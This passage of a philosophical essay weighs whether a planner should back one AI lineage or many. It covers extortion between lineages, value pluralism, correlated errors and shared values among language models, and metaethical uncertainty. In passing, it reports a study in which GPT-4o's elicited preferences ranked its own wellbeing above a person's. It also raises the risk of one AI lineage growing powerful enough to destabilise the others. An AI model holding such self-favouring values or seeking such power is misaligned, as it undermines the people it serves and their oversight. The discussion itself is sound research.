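Deliberate threats are more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit herself to mistreating huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether he gives in and loses the resources or refuses and the animals suffer, Bob would probably prefer that Alice had never existed.

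A small number of threats could cancel the gains from trade. In the earlier division of the galaxies, diversity raised expected value from about 0.5 to 0.99. Suppose terrible things are much easier to create than wonderful ones, so that a unit of resources spent carrying out a threat does a hundred times as much harm as a unit normally does good. If lineages spent 0.5% of all resources carrying out threats, the whole gain would disappear. At 1%, the future would be slightly worse than nothing.

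Refusing to make threats offers little protection. Lineages with the right values might be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. A legal system might prevent this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that all sides would accept one or that it would last.

A single lineage with no rivals has nobody to threaten it, so the risk of extortion comes from diversity. That risk is greatest for planners who think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. They might reasonably prefer one mediocre lineage to twelve that can bargain, unless the twelve also have a reliable way to stop extortion.

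### Several good ways of life

Value pluralists like Isaiah Berlin give a different reason for variety. In an essay on Machiavelli, Berlin contrasted the pagan virtues of ancient Rome, such as courage and public ambition, with Christian humility and forgiveness. For a pluralist, both are genuine ideals, but a society that fully achieved one would have to give up much of the other. Joseph Raz argued similarly in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that one person can't live both a life wholly devoted to action and a life wholly devoted to contemplation.

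Raz thought that such lives might be incomparable rather than equally good. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to the life of contemplation would make it better than the life of action, and often it doesn't seem to. A planner who agrees can't say that a galaxy of monks is worth 0.9 of a galaxy of explorers, but she can say that a future with both has something good that a future with only one lacks.

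Pluralism also removes a problem for the hedge. If only one set of values is right and each lineage is very likely to have it, most lineages agree, so extra ones add little. If many ways of life are good, each lineage can be very likely to have good values and still add something new.

Suppose twelve lineages follow different ways of life, and each way independently has a 60% chance of being truly good. A planner who backs one lineage has a 40% chance of ending up with no good way of life. Backing all twelve cuts that chance to about 1 in 60,000, and on average about seven of the ways turn out to be good, so the planner gains variety as well as a hedge against error.

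The gain depends on each way of life keeping most of its worth with a twelfth of the resources. A monastic civilisation with a million galaxies may be hardly better than one with a thousand. But if the worth of each way of life grew in proportion to its resources, and the planner added up their worth, twelve lineages would give the same expected value as one.

A single lineage with pluralist values could set aside some galaxies for monks and others for explorers, which would achieve much of what a pluralist wants. It would have more trouble realizing goods that require wholehearted commitment. Raz observed that people who excel in one way are often impatient with those who excel in another, as a quick and decisive person may be with a slow and careful one. Similarly, a lineage devoted to contemplation might agree in principle that exploration was also good but still neglect it for a thousand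 years.

In a draft paper described in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Bailey and Nguyen see a practical benefit in different people caring intensely about different things, such as curing cancer, helping the homeless and protesting against an unjust government. A society gets more of these things done that way.

Pluralists don't have to welcome every lineage. Bailey and Nguyen, for example, exclude Nazis. Berlin thought there were many genuine values, but not infinitely many, and that a human being had to be able to understand someone living by them. A lineage with very strange art and friendships might pass that test, but one that wanted only paperclips would fail.

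Pluralism gives a reason to hedge only when combined with doubt about which ways of life are good. A pluralist who already knows which ones are good would keep them all because each is valuable, not as a hedge against error. Given such doubt, pluralism supports keeping even a small number of lineages, as long as each is fairly likely to be good and is willing to leave the others alone.

### Living together without agreement

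Some AI researchers defend diversity without asking which values are right. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different geometry that is just as consistent and better suited to curved surfaces. They think AI safety can likewise do without the assumption of convergence, and will suit real societies better as a result.

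The image of sewing comes from the pragmatist philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to making a large, many-coloured quilt rather than getting a clearer view of a deep truth. Leibo and colleagues argue that many disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Societies hold together anyway because they have ways to manage conflict. Traffic laws let strangers share a road without agreeing on where to go, and members of opposing parties can pass laws without sharing an outlook.

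So they ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values. They answer that AI systems should fit the setting they work in. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from an assistant that helps people write comedy, but not from one that provides technical support. Communities would help set the rules for the systems they use, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over those systems.

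This is a good reason to want diverse AI, but it is separate from hedging against moral error. Someone who was certain which values are right would have no reason to hedge, but she would still need a way to live with neighbours who disagreed with her. A planner who was very unsure about values but had no neighbours would have a reason to hedge and nobody to make peace with.

Leibo and colleagues would probably also object to how the hedge treats disagreement. Anyone who hedges between two lineages assumes that at least one may be mistaken. The blogger Scott Alexander calls the habit of seeing disagreements as errors "mistake theory". Leibo and colleagues prefer a version of what he calls "conflict theory", in which people can have incompatible interests and values without anyone being mistaken.

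Their proposal doesn't require many lineages either. They allow that one underlying model could be the template for many specialised systems, with its developer keeping some basic safeguards in place. If that model's values were wrong in a way no community noticed, all the specialised systems might inherit the error.

A peaceful society can also be a very bad one if it wrongs those who can't cause trouble, such as chickens or contented digital servants. The risk of conflict gives people no reason to take account of them. Someone who only wants to keep the peace may therefore have no reason to look for such wrongs, but someone who hedges would want at least one lineage that might notice them.

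Supporters of the hedge could still adopt the institutions that Leibo and colleagues recommend, because trade, joint funding and protection from threats all need rules that lineages with different values will obey. Leibo and colleagues point out that people have many reasons to obey rules they dislike, including respect for a fair process, self-interest, fear of punishment and habit. They think the greatest danger is that one person, group or AI becomes powerful enough to destabilise the whole system. A lineage with that much power would have little to fear from punishment or to gain from compromise, so the planner would need to prevent any lineage from becoming that powerful.

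## What would agreement among AI lineages show?

Leibo and colleagues expect moral disagreement to last. But suppose fourteen AI lineages share the future for a century, and they all come to judge that it would be bad to fill a galaxy with copies of a single happy mind. The reason they agree determines whether a planner would be right to take this as strong evidence that the judgement is true, and whether she would be right to conclude that it no longer matters which lineage gets the galaxy.

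### When does agreement point to the truth?

The best-known reason to trust agreement is a theorem by Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. Suppose a jury must choose between two answers, each juror is more likely than not to be right, and the jurors make their mistakes independently. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains that the chance that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the number of jurors grows.

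*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) works out a case with fourteen advisers who each have a 70% chance of being right. If a coin toss settles ties, the majority is right 93.8% of the time. After an 8–6 split, the majority has only an 84.5% chance of being right. By the same formula, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in 140,000 cases.

When jurors do worse than chance, the theorem implies that adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. If each of the fourteen has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 23% of the time. People can check an adviser's record on factual questions, but nobody can check the judgement about the copies against a known answer. If Street is right about where human values came from, lineages that learned those values could easily do worse than chance on some moral questions.

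Lineages that are usually right may still not be independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all fourteen took their answer from one source, such as the same few books, and that this source also has a 70% chance of being right. Independent lineages that are each 70% likely to be right would all agree in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, but lineages with a common source would always agree. If all fourteen agree, the chance that they have a common source therefore rises from 1% to about 60%. The chance that their answer is wrong is then about 18%, compared with 1 in 140,000 if they were known to be independent. If the planner had initially put the chance of a common source at 50%, unanimity would make her about 70% confident in the answer, roughly the same as if she had consulted a single lineage.

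Sources of error are usually only partly shared. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for this case. If the votes of any two jurors have a correlation of γ, then *n* jurors produce a vote share about as steady as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent jurors. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand jurors count for about ten. At 0.8, fourteen count for 1.2.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can measure shared error on questions that have known answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that level, averaging the three models' forecasts would be about as good as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

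*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found something similar for rough numerical estimates. Across 105 pairs of small models, errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after reducing the influence of extreme cases. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. The study did not identify the cause. By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models with the same developer or basic design. It also found more among accurate models, which weakens the case for relying on better lineages to check one another.

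*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%.

The same could happen with moral questions. A planner who kept fifteen lineages might nearly always have one with the right answer, but that answer could lose if the lineages voted. With Colombian law, somebody can look up the answer and find out which model to trust.

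### Do AI models have the same values?

Values are harder to compare because there is no answer key, but researchers can still measure how alike the models' choices are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers used each model's choices to estimate how much it valued every outcome, then compared these estimates across models. The more capable the models were, the more alike their values were.

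Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this happens because large models learn from much of the same text. A planner would not want some of these values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on life-and-death dilemmas. The distance between model and human preferences fell by about a fifth with each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also differed less from one another.

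*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that five American and five Chinese models favoured when choosing advice. The researchers took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote possible responses that expressed different values, such as security, tradition or concern for others. Each model chose among the responses, and the researchers calculated how often it favoured each of ten values. The correlation between any two models' results was at least 0.99. Among 47 people in the United States, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

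These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. Each person answered only about 110 questions, while most models answered 15,000, so chance made the human profiles look more varied than they were. Two models could also favour honesty equally often but in different cases. Still, the average model's profile correlated at 0.99 with the average person's. One would expect this if all the models had learned from the same huge mixture of human writing, but it doesn't show that the average person is wrong.

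Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, looked at reasons as well as verdicts. They gave 500 short moral cases to human annotators and several models. Any two of the three leading models gave the same verdict about 91% of the time, compared with 88% for the annotators. For some cases, the annotators and models also chose which of ten principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises, made an act wrong. Overlap in these choices (the number of principles both participants chose divided by the number either chose) averaged 0.69 between leading models and 0.42 between people, but only 0.35 between people and models.

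The models therefore mostly agreed with people about what was wrong, but they agreed with one another much more than with people about why. Something in how companies build AI may give the models a common moral outlook that the annotators didn't share. But Machidon and colleagues warn that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict.

### How much similarity should we expect anyway?

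Similar answers may just reflect the question. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, reported that when 25 models each wrote fifty metaphors about time, the metaphors fell into just two main groups: time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. About 80% of the metaphors compared time to a river, but the rest included many different comparisons.

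Schaeffer and colleagues' main objection is that the original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to look less alike. When they instead took pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% of the pairs still passed the original study's test for high similarity. The original pairs passed two to three times as often, so some unexplained similarity remained. But nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

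Anyone who measures moral agreement faces the same problem that arises with metaphors. If fourteen lineages all condemn torture, they may share little except an understanding of the question.

Models also disagree much more when good values conflict. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models from four companies answered each request, and another model rated how strongly each answer favoured each value.

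At least two models disagreed substantially on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. These results show that models with similar average values can still disagree in hard cases, and deciding what to do with an empty galaxy would be one. The figures don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to create conflict.

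When models agree, more lineages of the same kind add little, whether their shared view is right or wrong. Knowing which it is matters mainly because the planner must decide whether to stop or look for a very different source of values.

### What developers want their models to value

Differences may also appear in companies' official documents. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected.

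In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that few people would disagree with any of the five, but that they often conflict. He also contrasts OpenAI's document, which consists mainly of principles and rules for action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. OpenAI's October update widened this gap by removing sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious.

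This difference could matter more than the lists of values. OpenAI wants its models to consider what a user might think on reflection, but not to treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. A lineage that followed this rule would leave the choice about the copies to people. A lineage whose developers had mainly tried to give it a good character might be more willing to form its own view. The planner would then have two lineages that both valued honesty and care but disagreed about who should decide.

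The documents are an imperfect guide to what models do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect its own document. Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against an earlier version, which all five were supposed to follow. The models disagreed strongly with one another in more than 26,000 scenarios. Some of that version's principles also conflicted, such as assuming that users mean well and refusing to provide dangerous information.

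Evidence is mixed on how far a model's values carry over from one setting to another. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and the change extended to scenarios outside its training. But Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 between the values that models endorsed in a questionnaire and those that guided their choices in the Reddit dilemmas, compared with about 0.4 for people. Two lineages that agree in every test could therefore act differently in a situation far from their training. Lineages could also act alike even if they describe their values differently.

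### Could competition produce good values?

Lineages might also come to agree because they have to live with one another. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made this kind of argument in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He was answering the fear that competition among AIs would destroy everything we care about, because any lineage that used resources for kindness or art would lose to one that used them for growth.

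Millidge points out that nature is intensely competitive but hasn't produced a single super-plankton that eliminates all the others. When a species becomes common, others gain an advantage by specialising against it, which limits its success. Human values also emerged from competition. A group that works together can beat individuals who fight one another, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. It also favoured anger at cheats, because cooperation collapses if cheats do better than cooperators. Millidge thinks cultures then turned these drives into ideas such as justice and duty, and that a society of AIs might develop something similar.

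He doesn't expect this to happen under all circumstances. He gives several conditions and discusses how AIs might fail to meet them:

| Condition | Why cooperative values need it | How AIs might not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Weaker agents can join forces against a strong one | One AI becomes stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from working together | Trade has to be better than fighting | Two AIs each want only one thing, such as paperclips or staplers |
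| A risk of cheating | Many values exist to prevent it | AIs read one another's minds, so nobody can cheat |
| Memory and reputation | Agents expect to meet again and remember who cheated | AIs merge, so there are no longer separate agents to deal with |
| Good communication | Agents need to negotiate and form coalitions | Probably not a problem, since AIs could share thoughts directly |
| Limited computing power | Agents rely on simple rules such as "do not steal" | AIs calculate exactly when betrayal would pay |

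The deal among twelve lineages described earlier shows why memory matters. In each round, a lineage gets 1.2 units of value if everyone contributes to the shared good, 2.1 if it alone secretly keeps its resources, and 1 if nobody contributes. If the others discover any cheating after the round and never contribute again, a purely selfish lineage will keep contributing only if the chance of another round is at least 82% after each one. It gains more by cheating if it expects a lower chance than that, or expects to hide what it did.

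The calculation doesn't require the lineage to care about anyone. The lineage could cooperate without fail for a thousand years and stop as soon as the calculation no longer favored cooperating. Millidge accepts that AIs with enough computing power might cooperate in this way without having values as moral philosophers understand them.

Readers of the talk raised other doubts. One thought evolution could have found many ways to make social animals cooperate, so social instincts might differ as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Another pointed out that AIs could develop trust, coalitions and even something like friendship without including humans. Millidge suggests aligning as many AIs as possible, making sure their values overlap in ways that are good for people, and connecting human brains more directly with AI systems.

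### Discovery, survival or taste

Suppose Millidge's conditions hold, and rival lineages all come to believe in keeping promises, punishing cheats and sharing fairly. People with different metaethical views could agree on how this happened and still disagree about what it shows.

A naturalist realist could regard agreement among AI lineages as moral discovery. In his 1986 paper "Moral Realism", Peter Railton argues that what is good for a person is roughly what they would want for themselves if fully informed. A thirsty traveller may want milk, for example, without realising that he is dehydrated and that water would be better for him. Railton takes what is morally right to be roughly what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. He thinks societies can learn what is right through experience, because people whose interests are neglected tend to become discontented and push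 for change.

Rival lineages could learn in the same way. If a rule ignored one lineage's interests, that lineage would resist it, so the rules that lasted would serve everyone fairly well. But only those with some power can resist, so agreement among lineages could be informative about how equals should treat one another and still be badly wrong about how to treat the powerless.

Debunkers see the agreement as only a record of which rules survived. If one lineage had been much stronger than the rest, the survivors might have agreed that obedience was the greatest virtue, and felt just as sure about it. Debunkers argue that the rules spread because they helped the lineages that followed them, whether or not the rules were true. Railton can reply that helping everyone involved is a large part of what makes a rule right. Debunkers who reject that account will see no connection between a rule's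 success and its truth, and evidence about the lineages' history would not settle the disagreement.

A subjectivist such as Ana would ask whether she likes the result. She might be delighted if the lineages had become kind and curious, even if only because kindness was advantageous. She might also find their agreement worthless. One reader of Millidge's talk said that corporations usefully have reputations and make agreements, but that "a world of corps only would be a dead one".

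Ana could still learn something from agreement among lineages that began with values like hers. If they reflected in ways she endorses and all reached the same view about the copies, she would have some evidence of what she would conclude after careful thought. This evidence would be much weaker if rivalry had shaped their views, because a view can help a lineage survive among competitors without being one she would reach by reflection.

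Competition is also a poor explanation for the agreement about the copies, because lineages can cooperate without agreeing about what each does with its own galaxy.

### Separating moral convergence from common training data

Current models might agree because reasoning leads them to the moral truth or because they learned from the same text. Under either explanation, future models that learn from that text should agree too, so more studies of similar models will do little to show which explanation is right. Researchers need cases where the two explanations lead to different predictions.

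Developers could train lineages on very different text. For example, they could remove every discussion of duplicate minds from one lineage's training data and see whether it came to the same view about the copies as a lineage that had read those discussions. They could also train a model only on writing from before organised opposition to slavery began. If it came to condemn slavery after reflecting, it could not have learned to do so from later writers, although earlier moral ideas such as the golden rule might have influenced it.

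A few results of this kind could be much more informative than thousands of comparisons between today's models. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10% chance that today's models agree because of moral convergence and a 90% chance that they agree because they share training data. She tests two lineages with separate training data on ten unrelated moral questions, each with two possible answers. She expects them to agree on each question with a probability of 90% if there is moral convergence, and 50% if there isn't. Agreement on nine of the ten would then raise her confidence in convergence from 10% to about 82%.

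Researchers could also train several lineages to hold a false moral belief, such as that the suffering of left-handed people doesn't matter, then let them reflect without further human input. If the lineages abandoned the belief for good reasons, reflection would have corrected their training. If they invented defences of it, that would suggest that agreement among ordinary models mostly comes from their training. The rest of their training data would have to be consistent with the belief, since otherwise they might drop it just to match most of what they had read.

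Lineages that start with very different views and come to agree are better evidence of convergence than lineages that agreed from the beginning. The evidence is stronger still if they are exposed to the arguments in different orders and reach the same view by different routes. It would be especially interesting if lineages whose human raters had opposing views came to share a view that neither group held.

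Some lineages would also need to reflect in isolation. If only those that dealt with rivals came to value fairness, competition would be the more likely explanation. Researchers could vary the rivals' relative power to test whether the lineages' idea of fairness changed with it.

Finally, shared factual errors could provide a baseline for weighing moral agreement. If two lineages give the same wrong answers about law and history, their agreement about ethics should count for less. Agreement on difficult moral questions would be stronger evidence if the lineages rarely shared factual errors. But if they were all neural networks that learned in similar ways, they could still share a bias that affected their moral judgements and not their factual ones.

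## How should someone unsure about metaethics weigh the hedge?

A planner may have to choose between one AI lineage and a dozen before anyone knows which metaethical position is right. She could treat metaethics as one more uncertainty by estimating how much value twelve lineages would add under each position, multiplying that by her credence in the position, and adding up the results. Expert opinion is an obvious place to look for those credences.

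### How divided are philosophers?

The 2020 PhilPapers survey received responses from 1,785 philosophers, about 23% of those invited. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 62% of those who answered the main metaethics question accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% favoured anti-realism. On a more detailed question that allowed more than one answer, about 32% chose naturalist realism, 27% non-naturalism (the view that there are moral facts over and above the natural ones), 21% constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. On another question, 41% favoured internalism, the view that moral judgement necessarily motivates, and 39% favoured externalism, which denies this.

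The planner can't use these figures as her probabilities, because a view's popularity isn't the probability that it's true, and the categories don't match the ones she needs. Subjectivism was not among the five positions, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that academic philosophers often class it as a form of realism. Neither question covered whether careful minds would converge, which largely determines how much a realist would gain from the hedge.

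Opinion also varies between communities. For the *Informal poll on moral realism among EAs at EAG Bay Area*, two friends asked about fifty people at an effective altruism conference whether they were moral realists, and found roughly two anti-realists for every realist. A planner who deferred to the people around her would therefore lean toward realism in a philosophy department and toward anti-realism at the conference.

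### Dai's case against confidence

Wei Dai thinks nobody should be confident about metaethics yet. In a draft called *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, Dai observes that people who work on AI safety often declare a metaethical position, such as anti-realism, and then build plans on it. They tend to be more cautious about ethics itself, perhaps because the problems with theories such as utilitarianism are better known. But every proposed solution in metaethics is controversial too, so Dai thinks no plan for AI should take one for granted.

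A wrong assumption about metaethics could do a lot of damage. Someone sure of anti-realism may conclude that people can't be mistaken about their own values, and that AI can safely just give them more power. Dai doubts this because competition for status can push values to extremes. In China, respect for parents became so demanding that someone was held up as a moral example for cutting off a piece of their own flesh to make medicinal broth for a sick parent. Such changes feel like moral progress to those involved. Dai thinks that if people with values this unstable could reshape the universe, the result could be as bad as a takeover by unaligned AI, because essentially random values would determine the future in both cases.

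One anti-realist replied that they shared this fear, though they felt no confusion about metaethics and preferred to call morality under-defined rather than unsolved. They think there are bad ways to reflect, even if reflection has no single correct result. Dai accepts that people with a settled theory can share the fear, but still expects them to make the problem worse if their theory is wrong.

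The same danger applies to the hedge. A planner certain of convergence might give everything to the first competent lineage, and one certain of subjectivism might exclude every lineage with unfamiliar values. If either planner were wrong, it might be too late to change course.

### A worked example

Suppose the planner divides her confidence among three positions and applies the rare-actor formula from the auction model to each. As before, *p* is the chance that a lineage pursues the right values, and *q* is the chance that it is a rival for the same resources. Nobody has measured these rates, so the inputs are invented and only illustrate how the calculation works.

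| Position | p | q | Value with 1 lineage | Value with 12 | Gain | Credence | Credence × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent realism | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.047 | 0.3 | 0.014 |
| Non-convergent realism | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.194 | 0.174 | 0.3 | 0.052 |
| Subjectivism, with alien lineages | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |

The total expected gain is about 0.067, and nearly four fifths of it comes from non-convergent realism, although the planner gives that position a credence of only 0.3. If minds converge, the first lineage is probably good enough. If subjectivism is true and the lineages are alien, all twelve will almost certainly miss her values.

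Some of her metaethical doubts therefore matter much more than others. Moving a tenth of her confidence from subjectivism to non-convergent realism would raise the expected gain by 0.017, while moving it to convergent realism would raise the gain by only 0.005.

She also needs to know how hard the moral facts are to find. If p and q under non-convergent realism were 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the total gain would fall from 0.067 to about 0.015, and nearly all of that would come from convergent realism. A realist who takes Street's argument seriously might well choose the smaller numbers.

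### What if the single lineage has human values?

The example overstates the hedge's advantage under subjectivism because it compares twelve alien lineages with one equally alien lineage. A planner who wanted only one would probably base it on human values. Suppose such a lineage has a 30% chance of sharing her idealised values, but is no better than the others at finding moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. The figures for both kinds of realism then stay the same.

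Replacing this lineage with twelve alien ones now lowers her expected value by about 0.05. If subjectivism is true, expected value falls from 0.3 to 0.0007, which at a credence of 0.4 is a loss of about 0.12. The two kinds of realism still contribute a gain of 0.066, which offsets only part of that loss.

She does better if she keeps the human-shaped lineage and adds eleven alien ones. But each newcomer has a 10% chance of being a rival, so when the human-shaped lineage does share her values, it wins on average only about 60% of the distant galaxies, assuming all twelve lineages are equally wealthy. Expected value under subjectivism therefore falls from 0.3 to 0.18, and the overall result is about +0.02.

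Even the sign of that result depends on her credence in subjectivism. If she splits the rest of her credence equally between the two kinds of realism, adding the eleven lineages helps only if her credence in subjectivism is below about 48%, and replacing the human-shaped lineage helps only if it is below about 27%. If she counted every anti-realist as a subjectivist and ignored people who gave other answers, the value of adding eleven lineages would be about +0.04 using the philosophers' split and about −0.04 using the split at the conference.

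She could also shape all twelve lineages on human values and let them develop in different directions. They would probably share many errors, so suppose they count as only three independent groups and that, under subjectivism, each group is as likely to be a rival as to share her values. The gain under non-convergent realism then shrinks from 0.17 to 0.04, but expected value under subjectivism rises from 0.3 to 0.47, and the overall gain is about 0.09. This is a larger gain than she would get from adding eleven aliens, but it depends on some lineages being easygoers. If every lineage that missed her values were a rival, the overall gain would be about 0.03.

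### Can value be compared across metaethical positions?

The calculation treats a value of 1 as equally important in every row. But 1 stands for the best possible future according to the moral facts under realism, and according to the planner's idealised values under subjectivism. She needs a reason to think that the two are equally important.

MacAskill and Ord state the general requirement in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, where choice-worthiness means the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. Its average across moral theories is defined only if each theory specifies how much better one option is than another and those amounts can be compared between theories.

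One approach is to rescale the theories until each has the same spread of values across the options. *Moral Uncertainty* discusses statistical methods of this kind. But rescaling could reverse the planner's decision. Suppose she has only two options, the human-shaped lineage or twelve alien ones. After rescaling, the gap between the options is the same size under every position, so only her credences matter. Her total credence of 0.6 in realism outweighs her 0.4 in subjectivism, so she replaces the human-shaped lineage. The original sum was −0.05 because nearly 0.3 was at risk under subjectivism while the gain under convergent realism was less than 0.05, and rescaling removes that difference.

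In *Against the normative realist's wager*, Carlsmith suggests a more natural comparison when two metaethical positions support the same ethical theory. If total utilitarianism is correct under both, saving a life can count the same whether or not its value depends on our attitudes.

But people's ethical views often vary with their metaethics. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who would be a total utilitarian if realism were true, but would otherwise see no value in creating extra happy people. If a lineage filled a galaxy with such people, this planner would count it as an enormous gain under realism and as nothing otherwise. She could still use the value each position places on the lives of existing people as a common unit. But different units could give different answers, and the table doesn't show which to use.

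### Should she act as if realism were true?

Some people think realism should dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. They argue that nothing really matters if realism is false, so all the value at stake is in the worlds where it is true. Carlsmith calls this the realist's wager and discusses the version about non-natural moral facts. Derek Parfit was drawn to this argument, and wrote that if naturalism were true, he and many others who had asked what matters "would have wasted much of our lives".

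A planner who accepted the wager for realism in general would drop subjectivism from the table and split her confidence equally between the other two positions. Replacing the human-shaped lineage with twelve aliens would then have an expected gain of 0.11 instead of a loss of 0.05. She would make the change even though she thought there was a 12% chance (0.4 × 0.3) that subjectivism was true and the human-shaped lineage shared her values, in which case the change would destroy nearly everything she would care about on reflection.

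Carlsmith tests the wager with a more extreme bet, in which an angel who knows the truth about metaethics offers you a deal. If there are non-natural moral facts, she will give you $100. If there aren't, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. If you think there is a 1% chance of such facts and a 99% chance that nothing matters, the wager implies that you should accept, because you gain a dollar's worth of value on average and the burning counts for nothing, but Carlsmith thinks the deal is horrible.

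One problem is the certainty that nothing could matter in a purely natural world. Suppose you give a 1% chance to things mattering in such a world, 10% to non-natural moral facts, and 89% to nihilism, the view that there are no facts about what matters or what anyone should do. Martha offers you a red button that saves one life if there are non-natural moral facts, and a blue button that saves *N* lives if there aren't. If only lives that matter count, you should press the red button whenever *N* is below 10. When *N* is nine, that means choosing a 10% chance of saving one life over a 90% chance of saving nine.

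The wager becomes even more demanding if value matters more when it is non-natural. If each life counts ten times as much in that case, you should press the red button until N reaches 100. Carlsmith also asks why non-natural facts should get the biggest bonus. The commands of a God who made the universe might seem to matter even more, and anyone can invent a monster whose commands are supposed to matter more than God's. Reducing Suffering's *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* makes a similar objection with a parody argument that people should pray to an all-good square circle because doing so has a tiny chance of producing more good than anything else could.

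The parody is most persuasive to someone who thinks realism makes no more sense than a square circle. A realist can answer that many careful philosophers accept realism, while nobody believes in square circles. This is a reason to give realism substantial credence, but a planner can do that without ignoring every other position.

Carlsmith's deeper objection is that the wager confuses nihilism with indifference. A nihilist doesn't think people should be indifferent to burning children, because nihilism holds that there is nothing people should be. A nihilist can still care about the children as much as anyone does. Carlsmith imagines three tribes who protect the same kind of temple. One believes that a god, Galumph, floats above the temples in a separate realm, another that Galumph is the temples, and the third has stopped believing in Galumph but still loves the temples. A sorcerer offers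 to add a few bricks to the temples of the two believing tribes in exchange for burning all thousand of the third tribe's temples. If only protecting Galumph counts, the tribes will accept unanimously, because the third tribe's objection doesn't count.

Some people drawn to the wager would answer that they can't see how anyone could work out what matters unless realism is true, so they may as well assume it is. This version doesn't claim that realism raises the stakes, and it needs no bonus for non-natural value. But it still seems to overlook that the third tribe knows perfectly well what it wants to protect. Carlsmith accepts that the wager is better than despair for people who would otherwise lose all motivation, but hopes they will find that they care about the other worlds too.

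The wager could also distort the planner's forecasts. Carlsmith thinks the more credible forms of realism predict that aliens and AIs would largely agree about morality, much as we would expect them to agree about mathematics. A planner who acted only on those forms would prepare for agreement she might not expect. A friend of Carlsmith's wondered whether to become less confident in evolution because it causes trouble for realism. That would be a mistake even for someone who accepts the wager, since a reason to act as if realism were true is not evidence for realism.

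### Can nihilism infect the whole calculation?

The planner's table leaves out nihilism, and including it may be harder than adding a row of zeros. A row of zeros would not change her choice. If she gave nihilism a credence of 5% and reduced her other credences in proportion, every total would shrink by 5%.

But assigning both options a zero under nihilism would mean that one lineage and twelve are equally good, and a nihilist denies this just as they deny that either is better. If nihilism gives the options no values at all, the sum contains 5% of something undefined, so the whole sum is undefined. Reducing the credence in nihilism to one in a billion doesn't help. MacAskill describes this problem in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013).

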